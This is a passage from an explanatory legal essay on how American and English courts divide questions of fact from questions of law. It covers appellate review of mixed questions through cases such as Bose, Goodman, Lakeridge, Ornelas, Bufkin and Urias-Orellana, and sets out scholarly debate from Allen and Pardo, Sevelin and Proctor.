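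Appellate courts also re-decide facts that other courts have found. In *Norris v. Alabama* (1935), Clarence Norris, a Black man whom a jury had sentenced to death, argued that the state kept Black citizens off its juries. The Alabama courts rejected his claim, but the US Supreme Court examined the evidence itself and found that he was right. Deferring to the Alabama courts would have made little sense, since Norris was accusing those courts of excluding Black citizens.

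The best-known modern case began in 1970, when the magazine *Consumer Reports* wrote that individual instruments heard through a pair of Bose loudspeakers "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers. As a public figure, Bose also had to prove actual malice, meaning that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. The engineer who had tested the speakers testified that by "about the room" he had meant along the wall. The judge did not believe that an intelligent man could have meant that, and concluded that the engineer had known the statement was false.

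In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court held that appellate judges must decide for themselves whether the evidence proves actual malice, despite Rule 52. It then ruled for the magazine. The trial judge could disbelieve the engineer's explanation of his statement, but this did not prove that the engineer had known the statement was false when he wrote it, since he might have chosen his words badly.

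Justice Rehnquist objected that what the engineer knew was a question of historical fact, and that the judge who had heard him testify was better placed to answer it. He was right that it was a question of fact. The majority's better argument was that without close appellate review, fact-finders could mistake clumsy wording for a knowing lie, and product reviewers might stop publishing honest criticism as a result.

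Courts also independently review other free-speech issues and whether the police forced a confession. Simon rightly complains that the justices have never properly explained why only some constitutional rights get this protection, although early cases suggested that all of them would. Concern about bias explains *Norris*, and the danger of discouraging speech explains *Bose*, but either reason could apply to rights for which the Court still defers.

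### General claims about the world

Courts also rely on legislative facts, which are general claims about the world that support a legal rule. For example, an appellate court might decide that breaking a speed limit counts as negligence in itself, partly on the ground that small increases in speed kill many more pedestrians. Kenneth Culp Davis, a law professor, introduced the term in 1942 and contrasted legislative facts with adjudicative facts, which are about the parties, such as a particular driver's speed.

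Courts accepted legislative facts without proof at trial before the term existed. In *Muller v. Oregon* (1908), Brandeis, then a lawyer, defended a law that limited women's working hours by giving the Supreme Court a large collection of reports saying that long hours were dangerous for women. Nobody had tested the reports at a trial, but the Court relied on them and upheld the law. Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, explains that judges at first treated such claims much like law, which they could research themselves. From the 1920s the Supreme Court increasingly wanted trial courts to take evidence on them. Since 1975 the federal rules of evidence have limited which adjudicative facts a judge may accept without proof, but not which legislative facts.

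The Supreme Court has been inconsistent about how closely to review findings about the world in general. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a trial judge had removed potential jurors who said they could never vote for a death sentence. A federal court found from social-science studies that juries chosen this way were more likely to convict. The Supreme Court doubted that clear-error review should apply to that finding, but it did not have to decide the question. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), prisoners argued that midazolam, the first drug in Oklahoma's lethal injections, would not stop them from feeling pain. The trial judge found that it would stop the pain, and the Supreme Court reviewed that finding only for clear error. Proctor reports that lower courts now disagree about which standard to use.

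She proposes dropping the category of legislative facts and asking what the court uses the fact for. Judges should treat the question as one of law if the court is using the fact to work out what the legal rule is, and as one of fact if the court is applying an existing rule. Her test would explain the difference between the two cases. The claim about juries would have helped decide what the Constitution requires of every jury. In *Glossip*, the rule against needless suffering was already in place, and the finding about midazolam showed whether Oklahoma had broken it.

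Proctor's test is clearer than asking whether a fact is general, but it can produce inconsistent results. Midazolam presumably works the same way in Ohio as in Oklahoma, yet trial judges in the two states could hear different experts and reach opposite conclusions about it. Appeals courts might uphold both findings under clear-error review, so one state could use a drug that a court had forbidden in the other. A single ruling from a higher court would prevent this, but the judges deciding how the drug works would not have heard any of the experts.

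Allison Orr Larsen, another law professor, criticizes the way lower courts often treat a general claim as binding once the Supreme Court has accepted it. Adam Steinman explains in a 2014 review of her work for the website Jotwell that they do so even if the justices took the claim from a source that nobody had challenged at trial. In a case about Wisconsin's voter identification law, Judge Easterbrook held that his court had to accept the Supreme Court's view that such laws increase public confidence in elections. Judge Posner replied that this created a "fact-free cocoon". If later research showed that the justices were wrong, he saw no reason to repeat their mistake.

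Larsen doubts that the Supreme Court deserves this kind of deference. Justices often choose facts to build an argument, and those who join an opinion may never have checked its footnotes. The justices also have no good way to test conflicting studies. She would let lower courts reconsider a factual claim unless the Supreme Court had clearly made it part of a legal rule.

The exception is meant to stop a lower court from getting around a ruling by disputing its factual basis. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending, partly because it thought independent spending of this kind did not cause corruption. Montana's highest court then upheld a similar state law on evidence that corporate spending had corrupted politics in Montana, and the Supreme Court promptly reversed. Steinman doubts that Larsen needs the exception, because the Montana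 court was bound by the rule that the Constitution protects this spending, whether or not the factual claim behind the rule was true.

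## Mixed questions: whether the facts meet the legal standard

An appellate court would normally have to accept that the driver was going 38 mph, but would decide for itself what reasonable care means. It would still need to know how much to defer to the trial court's conclusion that he was careless. American judges have disagreed about this for a century, partly because they haven't always meant the same thing by a "mixed question of law and fact".

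Newman separates three meanings of "mixed question" in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*. The phrase can refer to a question of fact and a question of law that arise in the same case, such as how fast the driver was going and what reasonable care requires. It can refer to those two questions together with the step of applying the law to the facts. Or it can refer to that step alone, such as deciding whether a driver going 38 mph with 150 feet of visibility failed to take reasonable care.

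Federal courts usually use "mixed question" to mean only the application of law to facts. Newman thinks "mixed" is misleading because a court can still tell the fact from the law. Bohlen called the phrase "unfortunate" in 1924, and a later federal court called mixed questions "elusive abominations". Judges have nevertheless used the phrase in more than 10,000 opinions.

Using the term "mixed question" only for the application of law to facts keeps appellate courts from deferring to errors of law. Suppose a trial judge believes that drivers need only be as careful as most other drivers on the same street, and clears the driver on that basis. An appellate court that deferred to the whole decision as one mixed question would let that error stand. If it took the parts separately, it could correct the legal standard, accept the finding about the driver's speed, and then decide how much to defer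 to the judge's application of the standard.

### Holmes at the railroad crossing

Holmes's scheme for instructing juries in advance, which Bohlen thought impossible, was part of a larger hope that judges would learn from experience. In *The Common Law* (1881), Holmes expected that a judge who had watched many juries decide the same kind of accident would learn what the community considered careful and could turn that knowledge into a fixed rule. Juries would then have less and less to decide. Bohlen expected no such progress. He thought a judge could give jurors only general directions, which they would use to construct a standard precise enough for the accident in front of them.

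Holmes got a chance to test his idea 46 years later, as a Supreme Court justice, in *Baltimore and Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman drove a truck toward a railroad crossing where a building hid the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He slowed to 5 or 6 mph, but a train going at least 60 mph killed him. In the two and a half seconds or so he needed to cover the 20 feet, the train covered about 220. His widow sued the railroad, and a jury found for her.

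The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Holmes acknowledged that courts usually leave due care to the jury, but he thought a clear standard "should be laid down once for all by the Courts". Under his standard, a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is close must stop, get out and look.

The rule lasted less than seven years. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), John Pokora was driving his truck across several tracks in Springfield, Illinois. Boxcars on the first track blocked his view. He stopped, listened and heard nothing. He then drove on slowly, and a passenger train hit him on the main line. The lower courts followed *Goodman* and would not let a jury decide whether he had been careful.

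Justice Cardozo, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, explained why getting out might not have helped. Pokora would have had to walk forward to see past the boxcars, return to the truck, and drive across with his view blocked again. If that took ten seconds, a train going 30 mph could have covered 440 feet. Cardozo also observed that hardly anyone gets out of a vehicle to inspect a crossing, so the rule did not describe what careful people do. He limited *Goodman* and sent Pokora's case back to the trial court.

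Holmes had based a rule for every driver on one accident, and the rule left out details that mattered in the next one, such as the number of tracks and the distance back to the truck. This is good evidence for Bohlen's view, at least for accidents in which many details affect what a careful person would do. Fixed rules work better when one fact matters far more than the rest. A legislature can also set a speed limit of 30 mph without claiming that everyone who drives at 31 is careless, whereas Holmes claimed to say what care required.

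### Elements of a crime

After *Pokora*, a judge could still withhold a negligence claim from the jury if reasonable people could not disagree about it. Judges do not have that power over the elements of a crime. The leading case is *United States v. Gaudin* (1995).

Michael Gaudin sold houses to buyers who took out federally insured mortgages, and prosecutors charged him with making false statements on the loan papers. The crime required a material falsehood, meaning one that could have influenced the federal agency's decision. The trial judge told the jurors that the statements were material as a matter of law, which left them to decide only the other elements of the crime.

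Justice Scalia, writing for the Supreme Court, divided materiality into three questions: what Gaudin had said, what decision the agency was making, and whether the statement could have influenced that decision. He treated the first two as purely historical. The government argued that the third was a legal question, so the judge could answer it. Scalia agreed that answering it meant applying a legal standard, but replied that juries had typically done this. A defendant has a right to a jury's decision on every element of the crime, including those that involve more than historical fact.

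In the pedestrian's lawsuit, a judge could decide that driving at 80 mph with the headlights off was negligent. If the pedestrian had died and prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter, the judge could not tell the jurors that the driver had been reckless, even if no reasonable person could disagree.

Under *Gaudin*, judges still decide some mixed questions in criminal trials. If the police searched the driver's car, the judge would decide whether the search was lawful, because its lawfulness determines what evidence the jury may hear and is not an element of the crime.

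### Who has the last word on appeal

In a footnote to *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), the Supreme Court admitted that it had reviewed lower courts' answers to mixed questions de novo in some cases and for clear error in others. Black workers at a railroad-car factory in Alabama had claimed that the company's seniority system was meant to discriminate against them. The trial judge found no such intent, and an appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court held that the company's intent was a pure question of fact, even though the whole claim depended on it, so the appeals court should have reviewed the finding only for clear error.

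In *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), a trial judge had to decide whether a potential juror's ambiguous answers about the death penalty showed that she was too biased to serve. He was applying a legal standard, but he mostly had to judge whether she meant what she said. The Supreme Court treated his conclusion as a finding of fact.

In *Miller v. Fenton*, a New Jersey detective questioned Frank Miller for about an hour, pretending to be a friend who wanted to get him medical help. Miller confessed to murder and then collapsed. The Court held that federal judges must decide for themselves whether such a confession was voluntary. It thought the main issue was whether the police methods were acceptable, even though voluntariness, like a juror's bias, also depends on a person's state of mind.

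Justice O'Connor wrote in *Miller* that choosing between the labels "fact", "law" and "mixed" is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis". Courts sometimes decide which judge is better placed to answer a question, then choose the label that assigns it to that judge. The admission was useful, but lower courts still needed a way to decide who was better placed.

The Ninth Circuit had already suggested a test in *United States v. McConney* (1984), which concerned whether an emergency had justified the way officers entered a man's home. Judge Norris asked what kind of thinking was needed to apply the legal standard to the facts. If the trial judge mainly needed experience of how people behave, the appellate court should defer. If the judge had to use legal concepts and "exercise judgment about the values that animate legal principles", the appellate court should decide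 the question afresh.

The Supreme Court adopted a version of this approach in *Lakeridge*, the case of the retired surgeon who bought a company's debt. According to Justia's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), appellate judges should choose the standard of review by asking whether a mixed question calls for "primarily legal or factual work". They should usually decide the question de novo if it requires them to explain or develop the law, and usually defer to the lower court if it requires studying the details of one case. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* reports that Justice Kagan quoted Scalia in calling such details "multifarious, fleeting, special, narrow facts that utterly resist generalization".

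Kagan treated the arm's-length question as mainly factual because the bankruptcy judge had heard the witnesses and knew the record best, and because answering it required very little legal work. Courts routinely apply the phrase "arm's length" without elaborating on it, and another appellate opinion about Rabkin's purchase would not have clarified the law for anyone else. The Court therefore held that appellate courts should review the bankruptcy judge's answer only for clear error.

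The result depended on the legal test that the lower courts had used. Justice Sotomayor questioned that test in a separate opinion, which three other justices joined. Under a different test, insider status could depend on how closely Rabkin resembled the directors and officers whom the statute lists. A judge might then have to explain which features of a director's position matter and why, which would be more legal work. An appeals court could therefore review the same romance and $5,000 sale more closely.

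### Carelessness and probable cause

Under the *Lakeridge* test, negligence is mainly factual. Whether the driver was careless depends on the rain, the visibility, his speed and the pedestrian's movements, and a decision about him would give courts little guidance on the next accident. *Pokora* shows the risk of an appellate court drawing a general rule from one accident. Newman cites federal appeals courts that call negligence a mixed question and still review a trial judge's answer only for clear error. An appellate judge who would have found the driver careless must therefore usually accept a trial judge's conclusion that he wasn't.

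"Factual" in this sense describes who should decide a question, and the answer may still depend on judgments about how people ought to behave. Courts treat as factual both whether two people dealt with each other like strangers, which may involve little such judgment, and whether someone was careless, which involves a great deal. An AI fact-finder told to answer every question that appellate courts treat as factual would therefore reach many of the normative conclusions that humans had meant to keep for themselves.

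Suppose the police searched the driver's car after the accident and found drugs. They generally needed probable cause, meaning facts that would lead a reasonably prudent person to believe the car contained contraband or evidence of a crime. If the driver challenged the search, an appellate court would decide de novo whether the police had probable cause.

The rule comes from *Ornelas v. United States* (1996). A Milwaukee detective noticed a car with California plates outside a motel and found its owner's name in a federal database of suspected drug traffickers. The two men using the car agreed to a search. An officer felt a loose panel by the back seat, removed it, and found two kilograms of cocaine. He had searched about 2,000 cars for drugs, so a loose panel that might suggest only wear and tear in an old car could suggest a hiding place to him. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to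 one, that appellate courts must decide for themselves whether such facts amount to probable cause. They still review the historical facts for clear error, and must give due weight to the inferences that local judges and officers draw from them.

The facts in *Ornelas* are at least as particular as those of a road accident. The Court accepted that one decision about probable cause will seldom be a useful precedent for another, and Scalia, the lone dissenter, thought this was a reason to defer to the trial judge. If courts considered only how much detail a judge has to absorb, they would treat negligence and probable cause the same way.

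The Court gave other reasons for the difference. Without independent review, one judge could allow a search and another could forbid it on the same facts, which would make a constitutional right depend on which judge heard the case. Police officers also need to know what they may do, and appellate decisions can gradually clarify the rules. Finally, courts defer to a magistrate who finds probable cause and issues a warrant before a search, so closer review of searches without warrants gives the police a reason to get a warrant.

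The Court's later practice gives some support to the argument about guidance, though that argument seems inconsistent with the statement that one case rarely helps with the next. Kahn-Fogel observes in *Probabilistic Presumptions in Fourth Amendment Decision-Making* (2021) that the Court still describes these judgments as case by case while increasingly endorsing presumptive rules. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Court held that an officer who learns that a car's owner has lost his license may normally stop the car, assuming the owner is driving. This rule resembles the one Holmes tried to set for railroad crossings, but it has a better chance of working because it settles only whether the police may make a brief stop, and it does not apply if the officer can see that someone else is driving.

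Newman suspects that the importance of a clear rule explains the difference between the two subjects better than the amount of factual work does. Police officers are trained and can learn what courts have said about searches. Most drivers will never read an opinion about negligence, and a standard for everyone who might injure someone else could hardly be more exact than reasonable care. His explanation is tentative and based on initial research, but it fits the cases well.

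### When veterans get the benefit of the doubt

The test proved hard to apply in *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), where the justices agreed on its wording but still disagreed about the case. Joshua Bufkin had served briefly in the Air Force and claimed benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder. One doctor diagnosed the disorder, two concluded that he didn't have it, and one thought doctors could disagree. By statute, the Department of Veterans Affairs must decide an issue in a veteran's favor if the evidence for and against him is in "approximate balance". The department's appeals board found one of the reports against the diagnosis especially persuasive, noted that the doctor who made the diagnosis had not seen Bufkin's military or medical records, and decided that the evidence was not in balance.

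In the opinions on FindLaw, the justices agreed that the board was finding facts when it decided how much weight each report deserved. They disagreed about the next step, in which the board compared the evidence on the two sides. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, called that step predominantly factual, so a reviewing court could overturn the board's conclusion only for clear error. A veteran could still get de novo review by arguing that the board had misunderstood what "approximate balance" means, or had given the benefit of the doubt to the wrong side.

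Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought that deciding whether the evidence on each side was balanced meant applying a legal standard, and that courts would have to develop rules for it. She imagined two doctors on each side, one of them a Nobel laureate who had discovered the condition and others just out of medical school. Equal numbers would not settle whether that evidence was balanced. She also compared the question to probable cause, where courts decide de novo whether the evidence is strong enough.

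Thomas had the better argument about the comparison itself. A court that accepts the weight the board gave each report has little left to decide except how close the totals must be, and his opinion already lets it decide that as a question of law. The Nobel laureate's reputation affects how much weight his report deserves, and Jackson agreed that this weight was a question of fact.

Thomas's explanation of why probable cause is different is less convincing. He said that probable cause is a constitutional standard, and that it requires courts to ask how a hypothetical reasonable officer would see the facts, a test they refine over time. But negligence also depends on a hypothetical reasonable person, and appeals courts defer to trial-level decisions about negligence, so his explanation depends mostly on the constitutional reason.

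### Questions of law that still get deference

In immigration cases, a mixed question can count as a question of law under one part of a statute, while under another part courts give the answer the kind of deference they give to findings of fact. Congress has barred courts from reviewing many deportation decisions, but they can still review "constitutional claims or questions of law". Whether a complaint counts as a question of law can therefore determine whether any court will review it.

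In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr*, two men with drug convictions asked to reopen their deportation cases long after the deadline. Their delay could be excused only if they had pursued their rights diligently, and the immigration authorities said they hadn't. Nobody disputed what the men had done or when. According to SCOTUSblog's *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that applying a legal standard to settled facts is a "question of law", which the exception allows courts to review. Justice Breyer reasoned that otherwise an official could state the correct standard and apply it absurdly, and no court could review the decision.

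In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the Supreme Court extended this to a standard that Congress had written. Situ Wilkinson, who came from Trinidad and Tobago, had helped look after his seven-year-old American son, who had severe asthma, and sent almost half his wages to support him. Wilkinson could ask to stay in the country if his deportation would cause the boy "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship". The immigration judge believed all the witnesses but thought the hardship would be no worse than what a child normally suffers when a parent has to leave. The boy had government medical insurance and a grandmother who could help care for him, and he had lived apart from his father for most of his life.

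An appeals court said it had no power to review that conclusion. The Supreme Court disagreed because the immigration judge had applied a legal standard to established facts. Justice Sotomayor accepted that the question required close attention to the family's circumstances but wrote that it was still a mixed question and therefore a "question of law" for this purpose. Courts still could not review the underlying findings, such as whether Wilkinson was telling the truth or how serious the asthma was.

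Newman thinks that some of this language departed from the *Lakeridge* test and was then rejected in *Bufkin*. That criticism is a little too harsh, because the Court in *Wilkinson* also said that a mixed question full of factual detail calls for more deferential review. The Court was interpreting a phrase that determines whether judges may hear a case, not deciding that they must answer every such question de novo.

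The Supreme Court made this explicit in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026). Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child in 2021. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family. The family moved several times, but men kept finding him. They demanded money and threatened to leave him like his brothers, and one assaulted him. The immigration judge believed him but denied asylum. Under the local appeals court's precedent, death threats counted as past persecution only if they were menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm", and Urias-Orellana had produced no medical or psychological evidence of that. The judge also thought he had been safe when he stayed away from his home area.

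He did not challenge the precedent, so the main question was whether the undisputed facts amounted to persecution. The Court held unanimously that judges must review the agency's answer for substantial evidence, as they would a finding of fact.

Urias-Orellana argued that the statute requires this deference only for "findings of fact". The Court replied that it had applied the same standard to the whole persecution decision in 1992, and that Congress largely copied the Court's wording into the statute four years later. This is a decent argument about what Congress intended. The Court also said that immigration judges mostly do factual work in these cases, including deciding whom to believe. That argument has little force where the immigration judge believed the applicant and the only remaining question was whether what happened to him was bad enough to count as persecution.

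Justice Jackson, who had argued in *Bufkin* that applying a standard to established facts is legal work, wrote the opinion. Her positions are consistent because she relied on a statute that she read as requiring deference. She explained that *Guerrero-Lasprilla* and *Wilkinson* concerned whether a court may review a deportation order at all, and that a different provision governs how closely the court reviews it.

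The same thing could happen to the driver. Suppose one section of a traffic law let courts hear appeals from license suspensions only on questions of law, and another told them to accept any conclusion of the licensing agency that a reasonable official could reach. Whether he drove carelessly would count as a question of law under the first section, so a court could hear his appeal. He would probably lose under the second, since a reasonable official could easily think that 38 mph was too fast in that rain. The right to appeal would still protect someone the agency called careless for driving 20 mph on a clear day.

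Before *Urias-Orellana*, appeals courts disagreed about how to review an agency's decision on whether the facts amounted to persecution. Valdez (2026), in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access*, counts six courts that reviewed the agency's application of the legal standard de novo and five that deferred. But the Supreme Court noted that the six courts in the first group had sometimes deferred on the whole question, and it cited a case from each. They apparently found it hard to separate fact from application even when their own precedents required it.

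Critics worry about how the ruling will affect asylum seekers. The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) argues that the ruling foreshadowed three decisions near the end of the Court's term that gave the executive branch extraordinary deference on immigration enforcement. A mistake about persecution can send someone back to people trying to kill him, which is a strong reason for independent review. But if the Court read the statute correctly, this is mainly an argument for changing the statute.

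The ruling also left open how courts should review mixed questions when a statute does not address deference. Urias-Orellana had argued that *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, required de novo review here too. The Court did not need to decide that because it had found a specific instruction to defer in the statute. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question* (2026) leaves open whether other litigants will raise the argument under statutes without such an instruction, and whether it would succeed.

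### The English tax case

English courts reached a similar result with different labels. In *Edwards v Bairstow* (1956), two men bought a complete cotton-spinning plant for £12,000, intending to sell it quickly, and made a profit of about £18,000 by selling it in parts. They owed income tax if this was an "adventure in the nature of trade". The tax commissioners, who heard such disputes, decided it wasn't. The tax authorities could appeal only on a point of law, and two courts thought the commissioners had decided a question of fact.

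The House of Lords overturned the decision. Lord Radcliffe agreed that the meaning of "trade" was a question of law. He also agreed that applying it was often a matter of degree, on which reasonable commissioners could differ, and said that courts should leave those decisions alone. But if the facts allowed only one reasonable conclusion and the commissioners had reached another, a court should assume that they had misunderstood the law, even if their written decision showed no mistake. Buying machinery purely to resell it at a profit was trade on any reasonable view.

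In American immigration law, applying a legal standard to the facts counts as a question of law, so courts can review it, but they must do so deferentially. Radcliffe left the application to the commissioners unless they went outside reasonable limits, which he called an error of law. Under both approaches, a higher court could correct an official who found that driving at 80 mph without headlights was not careless, but it would normally have to accept either answer about driving at 38 mph in the rain.

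His method gives judges less to argue about than the *Lakeridge* test, because they don't have to decide whether a question is primarily legal or factual before they know how much to defer. It also offers less guidance. If two sets of commissioners reach opposite but reasonable conclusions about identical sales, both decisions stand, and a trader cannot tell from them whether he will owe tax.

### Newman's objection

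Newman's main criticism of the *Lakeridge* test follows from his view that applying a legal standard to facts is always a legal task, even when a judge must first settle fifty disputes about what happened. He quotes Randall Warner, another critic, who objects that the most important factor in an appeal should not depend on "adding up the facts in dispute".

The best reply is that Kagan asked which court could do the work better and whether an appellate answer would help to clarify the law. Judges can answer both questions without adding anything up or treating application as a kind of fact-finding. Even if a task is legal, an appellate court may have little reason to repeat it. If the three appellate judges in the driver's case decided afresh whether he was careless, they would make "reasonable care" more specific only for drivers with nearly the same speed, rain and visibility, and almost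 no later case would match. Newman himself suggests that courts review an application closely when they want a clear rule, which is close to Kagan's second question.

His criticism is stronger as a complaint about predictability. Lawyers need to know the standard of review before they decide whether to appeal, and either side can invoke the "primarily legal or factual work" test when a question involves plenty of both. In 1943 the Supreme Court said of tax appeals that any general rule about what to review would depend largely on "the attitude with which the case is approached". *Bufkin* suggests that this is still partly true, since nine justices applied the same test to the same four medical opinions and two thought the remaining work was mainly legal.

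## Whether fact and law differ in kind

More evidence would not have helped the justices in *Bufkin* decide whether weighing the evidence on each side was a legal or a factual task. Some scholars think disputes like this have no correct answer, because courts use the words "fact" and "law" only to assign decisions to different decision-makers. Others think the two really differ, and that modern courts have moved the line between them.

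### The case against any deep difference

The American evidence scholars Allen and Pardo (2003) make the best-known argument for the first view in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*. They consider three ways questions of fact and questions of law might differ, and reject them all. An ontological difference would lie in what the questions are about, with facts being one sort of thing and laws another. An epistemological difference would lie in how people find out the answers. An analytical difference would follow from the two concepts themselves, so that anyone who understood them could tell which kind a question was just by thinking about it.

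The speed limit in the driver's case shows why someone might doubt the first two. "The limit on this street is 30 mph" is a statement of law, but it is true because legislators passed a statute and an official chose a number for the street. To work out the limit, a lawyer reads documents, checks that nobody has amended them, and infers what they mean. A juror also infers the car's speed from evidence, by looking at the recorder's data and considering whether the recorder was working. Either could be wrong, or only fairly sure.

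Witnesses testify about the speed and lawyers argue about the statute because courts label the first a question of fact and the second a question of law. If the accident had happened in Calais and the pedestrian had sued in London, the English court would have treated the French rule as a question of fact, and experts on French law could have testified about it. An American federal court would have treated the same rule as a question of law.

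The third difference is hard to maintain when someone applies a rule. *Law and Fact in Administration* (Proctor, 2026) takes an example from the US tax agency's guidance on who counts as an employee. Donna Lee sells cars for Bob Blue six days a week. The sales manager has to approve her appraisals of trade-ins, and Bob pays her a commission and buys her health insurance. The guidance concludes that Donna is an employee. Because Donna is imaginary, this conclusion is a statement of law, though a very specific one. If a real Donna worked on the same terms, a court could reach the same conclusion in the same words, but it would be applying the law to her case.

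Someone could do the same with the driver, starting from "drivers must take reasonable care" and adding the rain, the 150 feet and the 38 mph until the rule amounted to the verdict. No single addition obviously turns the rule from law into something else. Proctor notes that judges have called the question of whether someone is an employee factual in some cases, legal in others and mixed in others.

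Allen and Pardo conclude that courts use the labels "law" and "fact" for practical reasons, to allocate the authority to decide. They name three factors: the relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of "law" and "fact", and whether a matter is of general importance or highly specific and local. In the driver's case, the last two factors explain the easy questions. Everyone calls the car's speed a fact, and it matters only to this accident, while everyone calls the meaning of reasonable care law, and it matters to every driver. Whether 38 mph was careless has no settled label, but the question is specific to one wet street, which favors leaving it to the jury. Whether it was careless to drive at 80 mph with the headlights off would be just as specific, yet a judge could keep that question from the jury. The relationship between judge and jury has to explain why the two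 questions can be treated differently.

But unless something fixes the weight of each factor, this account could fit almost any result. Appellate judges decide probable cause afresh, even though it depends on details as specific as those of a road accident. The Supreme Court reviewed the answer to a general question, whether midazolam prevents pain, as a finding of fact. Allen and Pardo could explain both results with the factors that remain, but they could have explained the opposite results just as easily.

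### Replies to Allen and Pardo

Lawyers sometimes call a question legal even when a jury answers it, which would make no sense if the labels "fact" and "law" only recorded who decides. After Fox's Act, English judges still called libel a question of law, although juries now answered it. Solomon writes in *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice* that American juries have more power to decide questions of law in tort, the area that covers negligence, than in any other. Allen and Pardo can attribute this usage to conventional meaning, but the convention would still need explaining.

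*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004), a reply to a companion article by Allen and Pardo, accepts their criticism as general legal philosophy but argues that judges use "fact" and "law" more consistently than their account explains. It proposes that a question is factual if it has survived the court's initial screening and if answering it requires inductive inference about the events in dispute, which means reasoning from evidence to what probably happened. It treats every other question as one of law.

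The test works well for the car's speed, which jurors infer from skid marks and testimony, and for the speed limit, which they don't infer from evidence. The screening part also accounts for the driver at 80 mph, since a judge would keep that question from the jury. But the test has difficulty with the driver at 38 mph. Once the jurors have settled the speed, the visibility and the pedestrian's movements, they have little left to infer about the accident, but they still have to decide whether the driver was careless. They might infer by induction how careful people usually drive in heavy rain, but that inference concerns drivers in general, and what most drivers do does not settle what a careful one would do.

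Ellika Sevelin, a Swedish legal scholar, objects that the practical account doesn't explain enough. In *What about the non-legal facts* (2019), she takes up a suggestion that Allen and Pardo made in passing and then dropped, that the real distinction is between legal and non-legal facts. In an earlier student thesis, she accepted that law and fact might both be facts but pointed out that they could still differ in some other way, as whales and bats do although both are mammals. She also thought it circular to define the two by their legal consequences. If "law" means whatever the judge decides, then calling a question one of law can't explain why the judge decides it.

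Her distinction picks out a real difference. Without a legal system, the car would still have been going 38 mph, but the street would have had no speed limit. *Facts in the Law* (Sevelin 2017) adds that when a court finds a fact, it commits itself to proceeding as if the finding matched the world outside the law. If the jury finds that the car was going 38 mph when it was really going 32, the driver still has to pay on the basis of 38.

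This is a good answer to the claim that fact and law differ only in who decides them. It is less helpful about carelessness, which people can recognize without a legal system, although a court has to measure it against a legal standard. French traffic law is also a difficulty, because it is plainly a legal fact, yet an English court treats it as a question of fact. Sevelin could reply that only the court's own law counts as legal for this purpose. That seems reasonable, but it brings back the question of where a court's own law ends.

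### Where the lawmaker's rule runs out

Proctor's answer is that law ends where the person deciding can no longer claim to be describing someone else's rule. She calls this the formalist approach. It does not depend on a deep difference between fact and law, and she agrees that statements of both kinds are factual, philosophically speaking. The line concerns authority. Her argument has roughly four steps:

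1. Only a lawmaker can make law. Under the US Constitution, Congress makes statutes, and courts and agencies apply them.
2. A rule sometimes stops short of the case. "Reasonable care" does not include an answer for 38 mph in the rain.
3. Whoever closes that gap has to use their own judgment, and because the judgment does not come from the lawmaker, it is not law.
4. Courts sort questions under two labels, so the judgment counts as fact and belongs to the fact-finder.

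Proctor's first step is easier to accept for statutes than for negligence, since judges developed the standard of reasonable care themselves. Proctor accepts the common law as a source of rules, but someone might object that judges make those rules up as they go. *Finding Law*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that a judge has to decide an uncertain case, but that deciding it is different from making law, because the decision can bind the parties without changing the rule for anyone else. The article claims only that a legal system could plausibly work this way, which is enough to defend Proctor's first step but does not show that American courts do.

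The fourth step is the weakest. Proctor separates applying the law from finding the facts, so she could have given application its own label. She relies partly on history to group it with the facts, and her best example comes from the railroads.

In 1875 Congress let railroads take timber from public lands "adjacent" to their lines. Some companies went more than twenty miles for it, and the government sued or prosecuted them. In 1897 a federal appeals court held that a jury should decide whether land twenty-five miles away was adjacent. It recognized that the jurors would have to judge whether the company had used its right fairly, as Congress intended. In 1904 the Supreme Court rejected that decision and held that land more than twenty miles away was not adjacent as a matter of law. The Court observed that nobody can say exactly when twilight becomes night, but "it is easy enough to distinguish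 noon from midnight". It did not claim that every dispute about adjacency was a question of law.

The Court also had a more exact rule available. The Secretary of the Interior had told his officials to allow cutting in the survey sections that the railroad crossed, and perhaps in one more row on each side. The Court saw much merit in this rule but did not adopt it. Proctor thinks this was because the Secretary could direct his own officials' judgment but could not make law for a jury. She admits that the opinion can be read in other ways, and that nineteenth-century courts did not always follow the formalist approach.

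The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott drew a similar line for English law in *Questions of Law* (1998), arguing that applying a rule raises a question of law when the law requires one particular answer. On this view, whether it was careless to drive at 80 mph without headlights is a question of law, but whether it was careless to drive at 38 mph in the rain is not. This fits *Edwards v Bairstow*, in which the judges overturned the tax commissioners' decision because it contradicted the only reasonable conclusion. Endicott's view also explains how a judge can mislabel a question, which is hard to explain if the label only announces who will decide it.

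But people can disagree about whether the law requires an answer. The appeals court thought twenty-five miles was open to judgment, and the Supreme Court thought even twenty was not. Proctor calls the Supreme Court's conclusion contestable and perhaps mistaken. Her distinction is clear in principle, but a judge who is confident about finding answers in the law can classify many more questions as legal. When Holmes decided that drivers must get out and look for trains, he presumably thought he was stating the law of due care. A formalist could say that he was using his own judgment and should have left the question to the jury, but would need to explain how to tell the difference.

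### The functionalist view

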